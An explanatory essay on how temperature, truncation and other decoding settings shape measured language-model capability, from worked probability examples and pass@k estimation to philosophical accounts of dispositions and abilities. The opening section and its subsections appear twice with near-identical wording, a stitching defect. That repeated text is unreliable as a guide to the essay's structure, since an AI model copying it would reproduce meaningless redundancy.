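# Sampling temperature and decoding settings: do they reveal, limit or partly constitute what a language model can do?

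## How sampling settings turn a model's probabilities into answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to pick one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Users can adjust decoding through a few numbers called sampling settings, the best known of which is temperature. At a low temperature, decoding nearly always picks the most likely piece. Raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely pieces more often.

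The same network can solve a problem under one setting and fail it under another. This complicates the work of evaluators, the people who test models for developers, governments or buyers, because they must choose a setting before they can measure anything. It also makes it unclear whether the ability belongs to the network, to the network together with its decoding procedure, or to the whole spread of answers the network makes possible.

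### From scores to a token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. For a given input the network outputs one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and a function by the name of softmax turns them into probabilities. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, write it with a temperature that divides every logit. With l_v for the logit of token v and T for the temperature, the formula is:

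Pr(v) = exp(l_v / T) / Σ_w exp(l_w / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the logits are unchanged. The odds between two tokens a and b are exp((l_a − l_b) / T), so dividing the logits by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Odds of 3 to 2 at T = 1 become 9 to 4 at T = 0.5 and about 1.22 to 1 at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature, and no token's probability reaches zero.

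The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. As T approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1, and software treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to always pick that token, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same input should give the same answer. In practice, small rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, so a commercial service at temperature 0 may still return different answers to the same question.

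With every other setting, the software picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities and appends it to the input, and the network then computes new logits for the next position. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* calls this ancestral sampling when the software draws each token from the model's unaltered probabilities until it draws the end-of-text token.

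## How sampling settings turn a model's probabilities into answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A separate decoding procedure uses these probabilities to pick one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. Users can adjust this procedure through a few numbers called sampling settings. The best known is temperature. At a low temperature, the procedure nearly always picks the most likely piece, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely ones more often.

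The same network can solve a problem under one setting and fail it under another. This creates a practical difficulty for evaluators, who test models for developers, governments or buyers, because they must choose a setting before they can measure anything. It also makes it unclear whether the ability to solve the problem belongs to the network, to the network together with its decoding procedure, or to the whole range of answers the network makes possible.

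### From scores to a token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. For a given input the network outputs one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, write this function with a temperature that divides every logit. With l_v for the logit of token v and T for the temperature, the formula is:

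Pr(v) = exp(l_v / T) / Σ_w exp(l_w / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the logits stay as they are. The odds between two tokens a and b are exp((l_a − l_b) / T), so dividing the logits by T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Odds of 3 to 2 at T = 1 become 9 to 4 at T = 0.5 and about 1.22 to 1 at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature, and no token's probability reaches zero.

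The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero. But as T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit, and software treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to always choose that token, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same input should give the same answer. In practice, small rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, so a commercial service at temperature 0 may still return different answers to the same question.

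At other temperatures, the software picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities and appends it to the input, and the network computes new logits for the next position. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) uses the term ancestral sampling for the plain version, in which the software draws each token from the model's unaltered probabilities until it draws the end-of-text token. The probability of a whole answer is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The probabilities of all possible whole answers, at T = 1 and with no tokens excluded, make up the model's output distribution.

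Most systems do cut some tokens off. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, explained why this helps. They found that plain sampling from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave incoherent text, and they blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together take up too much of the probability. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one tail token, and everything after that token has to continue from it.

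Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 1 it is the same as greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that some contexts allow hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two, so any single k will be too small in some places and too large in others. Their method, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and that p is 0.9. The first two add up to only 0.8, so the procedure also keeps the third, drops the fourth, and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.95 to get about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. If one token had a probability of at least 0.9, the same p would keep only that token.

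Evaluators commonly use two configurations, greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, according to Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. The values for settings such as temperature are often based on little more than custom. Renze and Guven note that OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 accepted temperatures from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.7, while the one for GPT-4 accepted temperatures up to 2, with a default of 1. They add that OpenAI explained neither the defaults nor the change.

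### One question under five settings

An idealised case shows how much these numbers can matter. The first token of a model's answer is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. A can be followed by six equally likely endings, all wrong, and B by only one, which is right. Each wrong answer therefore has a probability of 0.1, and the right answer has 0.4.

Sampling at T = 1 gives the right answer in 40% of attempts. At T = 0.5 the odds of A against B go from 3:2 to 9:4, and B's share falls to 4/13, or 0.31. At T = 2 the odds narrow to 1.22:1, and B's share rises to 0.45. Temperature doesn't affect the later tokens here, because the six endings after A have equal logits and only one ending follows B. Greedy decoding always picks A, so it always fails. Top-p sampling with p = 0.5 also always fails, because A alone reaches the threshold and B is discarded.

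| Setting | Probability of A | Probability of B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| T = 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding fails here even though the right answer is four times as likely as any other whole answer. It compares single tokens, and A is the most probable token because its probability is the sum of those of six different wrong answers. Beam search, which carries several partial answers forward and compares their total probabilities, would find the right answer with a beam of two. Temperature is also applied to single tokens. Applying T = 0.5 to whole answers would square 0.4 and each of the six 0.1s, raising the success rate to 0.73, but applying it token by token lowers the rate to 0.31.

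The settings also interact. If the software applies temperature before truncation, top-p sampling with p = 0.58 discards B at T = 1, where A has probability 0.60, but keeps it at T = 2, where A has only 0.55. A report that gives the temperature but not top-p can therefore omit the setting that determined the result.

The example understates the harm a high temperature can do, because it has only two first tokens, and a very high temperature can at worst make them equally likely. A real vocabulary has a long tail of unlikely tokens, and a high temperature makes all of them more likely. If we add 50,000 meaningless tokens to the example, with a combined probability of 0.001, they hardly matter at T = 1. At T = 2 they take 83% of the probability, and the success rate drops from 0.45 to 0.07. Renze and Guven saw this kind of collapse in GPT-3.5 on a 100-question multiple-choice exam. Above T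 = 1 the text rapidly became incoherent, and accuracy reached zero at around T = 1.6.

Greedy decoding can also do better than sampling. Song and colleagues show this with a school arithmetic problem given to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A boy's ten karate classes cost $60 in all, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class, so how many classes can he miss? Greedy decoding gave the correct answer, 4, while 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong. But the greedy answer reached 4 through faulty reasoning. It worked out a price of $6 per class, subtracted that 6 from 10, and called the result four classes. In fact, the boy must attend six classes to keep the cost at $10 each, which leaves four to miss. The two results match by coincidence, so a grader who checks only the final figure would count the greedy answer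 as a success.

### Success rate and pass@k

The success rate on a question is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. The success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is the average of these probabilities. A success rate is always specific to the sampling settings used, as the table shows.

Some uses allow more than one try. A programmer can generate many candidate programs, run each against a set of tests and keep one that passes. For this situation, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They took the measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues. If each answer is an independent draw with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

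In the A/B example at T = 1, ten tries all fail with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.006, so pass@10 is 0.994. It is 0.975 at T = 0.5 and 0.997 at T = 2. The gap between those two temperatures is 14 percentage points on a single try but only about two over ten tries. Greedy decoding gives the correct beginning a probability of zero, so every try starts with the same wrong beginning and pass@10 stays at 0, which more tries would not change.

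Evaluators do not know p and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of answers. Chen and colleagues generated n answers per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong. The quotient is thus the share of possible selections without a single correct answer. They used n = 200 and values of k up to 100.

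Chen and colleagues warn that substituting the observed fraction c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased result. For example, suppose the true success rate is 0.40, k is 2, and the evaluator generates two answers. The true pass@2 is 0.64. If both answers are wrong (probability 0.36), the estimator and the substitution both return 0. If both are right (probability 0.16), both methods return 1. If exactly one is right (probability 0.48), the estimator returns 1, but the substitution returns 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. Over many repetitions, the estimator averages 0.64 and the substitution averages 0.52.

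The two measures can differ widely for the same model. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on computer code, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples. Among the problems they print as examples, single samples passed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even at 0.005, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of 100 independent samples passed. These figures also depend on a decoding choice, since all the sampling used top-p with p = 0.95.

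Two cautions apply to pass@k as a measure of what a model can do. First, it counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, which assumes, as Chen and colleagues say, an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the right sample. A user without such a check can't tell which answer to keep. Second, the average benchmark score doesn't determine pass@k. A model that scores 40% has a pass@10 of 0.994 if its success rate is 0.4 on every question, but only 0.40 if it always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the rest.

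### The fragile glass

Philosophers have long studied dispositions, which are properties that concern what a thing would do and that it may have without ever doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck, whether or not anyone strikes it. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, distinguishes the disposition (fragility) from its manifestation (shattering) and from the circumstance in which it shows (striking), which is called a manifestation condition. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that the capabilities of AI systems are also dispositions, stable features that link conditions to behaviour, and that evaluators should stop confusing them with observed performance.

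The simplest account defines a disposition with a conditional. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, considered this account refuted and credited the refutation to the philosopher C. B. Martin. In Lewis's version of the counterexample, a sorcerer is ready to cast a spell that toughens a fragile glass the moment anything hits it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is fragile now, since it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if it vanishes when put to the test.

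A glass in packing material also doesn't break when struck, but its inner structure stays the same. The packing blocks the process that leads from the blow to the break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the packing a masker of the disposition, usually shortened to "mask". If sampling settings hide an ability at all, they hide it in this second way, because they leave the network's parameters unchanged. Switching the A/B model from greedy decoding to T = 1 brings back the right answer in 40% of attempts, much as unpacking the glass lets it break when struck.

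The encyclopedia also describes mimickers, which produce a disposition's manifestation in something that lacks the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it ends up in pieces if someone strikes it and a man who hates the sound tears it apart. The greedy answer to the karate problem is arguably a case of mimicking, because the number was correct but the process that produced it would give wrong numbers on most problems of the same kind.

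Lewis doubted that talk of masks adds much. We can say either that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and an antidote masks this disposition, or that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote. He suspected that these were only two "styles of book-keeping". The same suspicion applies to language models. "The model can solve the problem, but greedy decoding masks it" and "the model can solve the problem at T = 1" predict exactly the same outputs. The choice between them matters when someone asks, without naming a setting, whether the model can solve the problem, as developers, regulators and newspapers usually do.

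Chance makes a language model's dispositions harder to describe than the glass's. "It would answer correctly if asked" is a poor description of a model that answers correctly four times in ten. One account in the encyclopedia, by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, fits such a model better. On their account, a thing has a disposition if it would show the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the condition holds. The encyclopedia's objection is that nobody knows how to count or weigh the cases. This is mostly not a problem for a language model at one fixed setting, because the token probabilities supply the weights. It becomes a problem again when the cases include different settings, because nothing in the mathematics determines how much a failure under greedy decoding should count against a success rate of 0.40 at T = 1.

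### Three roles for the settings

One answer treats the settings as manifestation conditions: the capability belongs to the network, and the settings are circumstances in which it shows or stays hidden. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a model with the function that maps tokens to logits, and count the temperature and the sampling method among the background conditions of a test. On this view, the A/B model can solve its problem, at least if 40% is reliable enough to count, and greedy decoding masks that capability. Lewis's assumption that exact duplicates have the same dispositions also supports this view. Two copies of a network are still duplicates if one runs on a server that decodes greedily and the other on a server that samples, so they would have the same dispositions.

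Another answer is that the settings are part of the system that has the capability. A list of logits doesn't solve a problem until something picks a token. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, give the example of a battery, a wire and a bulb socket, which have the disposition to light a bulb only when all three are combined. If decoding works like the wire, then the network with a sampler at T = 1 and the same network with a greedy decoder are two different systems, and only the first can solve the problem. Lewis also allows for this possibility, since he holds that a two-part system can have dispositions of its own, alongside those of its parts.

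The settings may also be no more than a way of reading the capability. On this view, the capability lies in the output distribution, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 before anyone chooses a setting, and the decoding procedure reflects that distribution more or less faithfully. This fits a definition in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them. A task counts as impossible for the model if that probability is below a vanishingly small threshold. The model has the capability if the probability is above a second, higher threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. The zero in the greedy row of the table is then a fact about greedy decoding, which follows a single path through the distribution and misses the right answer despite its 40% probability.

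## The view that a capability belongs to the model, with sampling settings as test conditions

Harding and Sharadin make the most detailed case for treating sampling settings as mere test conditions. They ask what makes a sentence like "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam" true, which depends on what "GPT-4" refers to. They take the name to refer only to the function from tokens to logits, which the network's parameters and architecture determine. They treat whatever engineers add to this function as a background condition of a test, including the decoding procedure with its temperature, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and the hidden instructions and filters of commercial products.

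Harding and Sharadin draw the line around the model at its parameters and architecture because evaluators already change the additions, such as sampling settings, from one test to the next and still speak of the same model. This division also leaves room for tests that read token probabilities directly from the network without sampling. They admit that the line is largely a convention, and they would count an addition as part of the model if every evaluation held it fixed. Voudouris and colleagues use a similar division. They measure a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given properties π of the context and properties θ of the system, and they vary π while holding the system fixed. Temperature could belong to either π or θ. But when they describe what causes a right or wrong answer in mathematics, they identify the system's contribution as its parameters and architecture,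 as Harding and Sharadin would.

### Kevin and the Ming vases

Kevin, an invented character in Harding and Sharadin's paper, can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he misjudges one because the room is dark or he is distracted, nobody would conclude that he has lost his skill. The example illustrates the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance. Competence is the underlying ability, which is in Kevin's head and stays the same from room to room. Performance is what he does on a given occasion, and it also depends on things like the lighting, so a failed performance doesn't prove a lack of competence.

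Harding and Sharadin think that evaluators of language models regularly overlook this. Researchers have raised models' scores by putting worked examples in the prompt, changing the sampling procedure and cutting the text into tokens differently, without changing the parameters. They argue that it is natural to describe these as changes in how the capability is elicited, rather than in the capability itself. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) supports them with a comparison from psychology. Limited memory or motor control sometimes makes infants and animals fail tasks they understand. Language models' results likewise differ depending on whether researchers ask them outright if a sentence is grammatical or compare the probabilities the network gives to sentences. But the same work warns that high scores don't prove competence, since a model may reach them through a shallow shortcut.

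Lighting affects what reaches Kevin's eyes, whereas temperature acts on the logits after the network has computed them, a difference Harding and Sharadin don't discuss. With temperature, it is more as if Kevin wrote down how likely he thought each verdict was and an assistant decided which one to announce. The lighting comparison fits better from the second token on, because each chosen token becomes part of the network's input. One unlucky draw can then give the network a bad beginning to continue from.

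### "Some conditions" and "trying"

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) said that researchers had no rigorous idea of what a capability is, only an implicit one, that it means performing well on tasks of some type. Harding and Sharadin offer a more precise version, which they call the orthodox analysis. It holds that a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does the task across a range of suitable questions. This definition belongs to an older family of philosophical accounts that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), equate being able to do something with doing it in some possible situation that meets certain requirements.

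The definition requires success under only some conditions, so failure at one temperature can't disprove a capability. The A/B model fails every time under greedy decoding and succeeds in 40% of attempts at T = 1, and only the better result matters. To disprove a capability, an evaluator would have to show that no combination of temperature, truncation and prompt produces reliable success.

This is more feasible than it sounds for the sampling settings alone, although the following argument is not in Harding and Sharadin's paper. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, and top-k and top-p only remove tokens from the bottom of it. A token in rank r has r − 1 others that are at least as probable, so its own probability can't exceed 1/r. If the right letter on a multiple-choice question ranks fourth, none of these settings will make the model pick it more than a quarter of the time.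 In the A/B example, the right beginning ranks second, which limits the success rate to one half. Checking the logits can therefore rule out a success rate above such a limit for all of these settings, though a better prompt might still exceed it.

Harding and Sharadin reject the orthodox analysis because it also credits models with abilities they don't have. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised their labels, or because he goes by scratches and the forgeries in this collection happen to be the most scratched. A language model can be right by coincidence too. If a prompt tells it to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, its answer will be correct, and it would get a perfect score if an evaluator wrote the right sum into every prompt. Harding and Sharadin also cite real cases, including McCoy and colleagues' finding that BERT, an early Google model,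 owed much of its success on tests of logical inference to crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

Their own proposal, the conditional analysis of model abilities, adds a condition. A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably a success when that output is best explained by its being directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying", but don't claim that the model has intentions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted the definition.

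Under their behavioural test for trying, the output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should alter the answer, but rewording "what is 23 + 34" as "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model instructed to say 57 fails the test because it still says 57 when 23 becomes 24.

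The evaluator has to pick a change that distinguishes doing the task from whatever else the model may be doing, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. In the karate problem, for example, the greedy answer was right only by coincidence, because it subtracted the price of a class from 10. Raising the total cost from $60 to $70 wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same steps then give 3, which is also correct. Raising the parents' limit from $10 to $12 per class would expose it, because the right answer becomes 5 and the faulty steps give 4 or 6, depending on whether the 10 stood for the number of classes or the limit.

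To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin would run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and check whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set. The evidence gets weaker as more outputs are discarded. They sort prompting methods along the same lines, suggesting that worked examples help to get a model to try the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes its attempts more successful. They don't sort temperature, which could plausibly have either effect. A model that attempts half the questions and gets 80% of those right scores 40%, as does a model that attempts all of them and gets 40% right. If half the questions is a broad enough sample, the first model is more capable under the conditional analysis.

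### Each model under its own best conditions

Harding and Sharadin argue that testing language models under identical conditions can be unfair. Suppose Kevin and Elyna can both recognise Ming vases, but Elyna can do so only while humming show tunes. An exam in a silent room would put her at a disadvantage that Kevin doesn't have. Models differ in their architecture and training, so the same prompt and sampling settings are likewise unlikely to hold them all back equally. Harding and Sharadin criticise HELM, a benchmark project by Liang and colleagues, for giving every model the same prompts and forgoing "model-specific incantations". They say a fair comparison of capabilities looks for the conditions in which each model does best.

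The choice of decoding settings can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model scores 60% under greedy decoding and 72% at T = 0.8, while another scores 65% and 66%. The second model leads when both use greedy decoding, but the first leads when each uses its better setting. Harding and Sharadin would rank the models by their better settings, provided that the first model really is better at T = 0.8 and its higher score isn't just luck from testing several settings. Their requirement that the model try to do the task prevents abuse of this freedom to choose test conditions, because it excludes prompts that contain the answer.

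"Best conditions" has to mean one set of conditions for all the questions, because the definition requires conditions in which the model succeeds across questions. Suppose one prompt makes a model answer yes to every question and another makes it answer no. Someone who knows the answers could then get a perfect score from the model by picking the prompt for each question, but the score would reflect only that person's knowledge.

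A capability in this sense may be of little use to someone who can't change the conditions. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but loses the ability to do so in that deployment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difference in people, using the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any racquet and so has the general ability to serve but is in no position to do so. Similarly, a company that offers the A/B model with greedy decoding only is selling a product that can't solve the problem, even if the model can. A buyer needs to know what the product can do, while a regulator who worries that someone might steal the parameters needs to know what the model can do.

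The definition also doesn't distinguish a model that succeeds at any temperature between T = 0 and T = 1 from one that succeeds only near T = 0.7. According to the encyclopedia, Simon Kittle proposes calling an ability global if its owner can exercise it in a wide range of circumstances and local if the range is narrow, with many degrees in between. An evaluator could then report that both models have the capability but that the second has it far more locally.

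### What happens at very high temperatures

Harding and Sharadin invented a model called UNIFORM to show why a capability has to be reliable. UNIFORM ignores its input and draws each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. It could by luck produce any answer that a language model gives, but it has almost no capabilities. Similarly, someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in one sense, but had no control over the result.

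Every model approaches UNIFORM as its temperature rises. As T grows without limit, l_v / T approaches zero for every token, so exp(l_v / T) approaches 1 and each token's probability approaches one divided by the size of the vocabulary. This raises an objection that Harding and Sharadin do not consider. The parameters are the same at every temperature, so if the model at a very high temperature is as incapable as UNIFORM, it may seem that the capability never belonged to the parameters.

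But the two are alike only in their outputs at that temperature. If a network gives the right token a logit 10 higher than that of its nearest rival, the odds between them are about 22,000 to 1 at T = 1 and only 1.1 to 1 at T = 100. The logits still differ by 10, so lowering the temperature makes the right token likely again. A network that behaves like UNIFORM at T = 1 has equal logits, so its probabilities are equal at every temperature. The model therefore succeeds under some conditions and UNIFORM under none, which is all that the definition requires.

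The random seed, the number that fixes the software's random draws, complicates this reply. Harding and Sharadin mention it as part of the decoding procedure. If evaluators could choose it freely, they could search for a seed with which UNIFORM answers a whole test correctly by chance, and on the orthodox analysis, UNIFORM would then have the ability. It would still lack the ability on the conditional analysis, because with that seed it would give the same answers to any other questions. The simplest remedy is to require success across seeds, which a success rate already measures.

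The reply shows that the view is coherent, but not that decoding contributes nothing. We can also hold the network fixed and change only the temperature, and then the temperature accounts for the whole difference between noise and a right answer.

### Decoding procedures that do the task

A decoding procedure can do more than divide logits by a number. A programmer could write one that ignores the logits, finds the sum in the prompt, works it out and prints the digits. If this counted as a background condition, every network would be able to add, including UNIFORM. UNIFORM would also pass the behavioural test for trying, since the output would change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded. A procedure that keeps drawing answers until one passes a perfect check raises the same problem less obviously, because even UNIFORM will eventually succeed. If the answer is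 one token out of 50,000, this takes 50,000 draws on average.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that very complex additions, such as programs that chain several calls to a language model, create a new model. But complexity is a poor guide, because a calculator needs only a few lines of code. A better test, which is not theirs, is to keep the decoding procedure and replace the network with UNIFORM, which gives every token equal logits. If the system still produces right answers reliably, the procedure supplies the ability. Greedy decoding, temperature and truncation can produce right answers from equal logits only by luck, so they count as test conditions. The calculator and, with enough draws, the perfect checker still produce right answers reliably, so they do not.

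Majority voting is a borderline case. The procedure draws several answers and returns the most frequent one. With UNIFORM the votes would scatter over meaningless strings, so voting contains no knowledge of the task. But it can greatly improve a model's results. At T = 1 the A/B model's right answer is four times as likely as any wrong one, so it tends to win the vote. Five votes, with ties broken at random, raise the success rate from 0.40 to 0.60, and a hundred votes raise it above 0.999. (If a wrong answer were the most common, more votes would eventually bring the rate down to zero.)

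Without voting, no temperature raises this model's chance of a correct answer above one half, and few people would call that reliable. Whether the model can solve its problem therefore depends on whether voting counts as a test condition. One reason to count it is that the votes are all the network's own answers, and the procedure isn't given the right one. One reason not to is that the network never compares its answers with one another, and this comparison turns a 40% chance into near certainty. The UNIFORM test shows where the knowledge comes from but not whether the reliability belongs to the model, so it seems safer to ascribe the 0.40 to the model and the 0.999 to the model with a hundred votes.

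Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, present a procedure that is harder still to classify. It aims to sample whole answers in proportion to a power of their probability. They prove that a low temperature does not do this, as the A/B example illustrated. The procedure generates a stretch of text, goes back to a random position, regenerates everything from there and compares the two versions. The more probable the new version is under the model relative to the old one, the more likely it is to replace the old one. After several rounds, the procedure moves on to the next stretch.

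On tests of mathematics, programming and science, models with this sampler nearly matched, and sometimes beat, versions further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Karan and Du used no further training and no checker, and concluded that existing models are "much more capable at single-shot reasoning than current sampling methods reveal". *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) presents a method that reaches the same kind of distribution more than ten times faster, and also describes the reasoning ability as largely latent in the original model.

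This sampler would not improve UNIFORM, because UNIFORM makes all answers of the same length equally probable and so provides no basis for selecting among them. The improvement must draw on information in the network. Still, "reveal" understates the role of a procedure that repeatedly writes and compares drafts. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) also speaks of revealing existing capacity, on the grounds that modest fine-tuning towards the same distribution increased pass@k. This is weaker support for a claim about the original model because, as Harding and Sharadin point out, fine-tuning produces a different model, and its success is only indirect evidence of what the original could do.

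### Testing for trying when answers vary

Random sampling also makes the behavioural test for trying unreliable. The test requires the same output after an irrelevant change, but at T = 1 the A/B model gives the same answer twice in only 22% of pairs (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²), even if the prompt doesn't change, so it would fail the stability requirement 78% of the time. It would also sometimes meet the sensitivity requirement by chance, since its answers vary anyway. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but the A/B model never succeeds under it, so the evaluator would be testing the model in the wrong conditions.

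The test can be repaired by comparing distributions of answers, a step Harding and Sharadin do not take. For two prompts at the same settings, the evaluator takes the difference in probability for each possible final answer, ignores the signs, adds the differences up and halves the sum. The result, known as the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. A model then counts as trying to do the task if irrelevant changes to the prompt produce a small distance and relevant changes a large one. With invented numbers for a model that is somewhat unreliable at addition, the comparison looks like this:

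| Prompt | 56 | 57 | 58 | 59 | Distance from first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| What is the sum of 23 and 34? | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.04 |
| What is 24 + 34? | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The new wording barely changes this model's output probabilities, while the new number changes them a great deal, so the model counts as trying to add even though it is wrong 30% of the time. UNIFORM fails because its distance is 0 in both cases, which means it isn't sensitive to the new number. Under greedy decoding every probability is 0 or 1, so the distance is also 0 or 1, and the original test is a special case of this one. In practice evaluators would have to estimate the probabilities from samples. Two batches of answers to the same prompt will already differ by chance, and an irrelevant change should add little to that difference.

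The requirement of success needs a similar reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, but she still has the ability. On Romy Jaster's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, having an ability means succeeding in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. This avoids the problem much as Manley and Wasserman's account does for dispositions. For a language model at fixed settings, the proportion is the success rate among its attempts.

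The repair has a drawback, because Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards individual outputs that are not attempts, and we can't identify those outputs from a distribution. If a model refuses to answer 30% of the time and adds the numbers otherwise, the evaluator has to remove the refusals before applying the test to the remaining answers.

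## The view that a capability belongs to the model together with its decoding procedure

Two teams can test the same network, one with greedy decoding and the other at T = 1, and publish different scores under the same model name. Harding and Sharadin would say the teams tested one model under two conditions, while Voudouris and colleagues would say they tested two systems. People use "model" for at least four things: the bare function that the parameters define; that function in deployment, with its hidden instructions, sampling strategy and safety filters; the deployed model in conversation with a user; and the whole product, which may include search tools and fact-checkers. Voudouris and colleagues call each of these "a different system with different dispositions". They insist that evaluators say which one they measured, though they don't think any one of the four is always the right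 choice.

It is often unclear what a published score measures. Voudouris and colleagues complain that a single benchmark score may reflect the network combined with its instructions, filters and tools. The problem is worst in tests of "human uplift", in which a group of people tries to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system, with an AI system's help. The outcome also depends on the group's size, skills and motivation, so it is unclear whether the result describes the AI system or the team.

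### The glass and the box

Voudouris and colleagues compare a deployed model to a fragile glass in a protective box. If someone drops the box and the glass survives, they have learned that the glass and box together can withstand the drop, but they can't conclude that the glass is sturdy. Similarly, a filtered product's base model may be able to write harmful text even if the product never has. Measurements of the glass and of the pair can inform each other. A hard enough shake will break the glass inside its box, and we can better predict how hard if we know how fragile the glass is and how much the box absorbs.

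When evaluators test whether a model can write a working program, in practice they always observe the model together with a decoding procedure, because something has to choose each token before the network can compute the next logits. They can't separate the two for this test, as we could take a glass out of its box and strike it.

Pairing the same model with a different decoding procedure can greatly change the result. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring skill at arithmetic by increasing the number of steps in a problem and finding the highest number at which the system still succeeds with high probability. Suppose that at each step a network gives the right token a probability of 0.98 and a single wrong token 0.02, and that one mistake makes the answer wrong. At T = 1 the success rate over n steps is 0.98^n, which stays above one half for up to 34 steps. At T = 0.5 the odds at each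 step rise from 49:1 to 2,401:1, and the success rate stays above one half for up to 1,664 steps. Greedy decoding never makes a mistake in this example. The limit of 34 steps therefore applies to the network with a sampler at T = 1, and it would be badly misleading as a description of the network with another decoding procedure.

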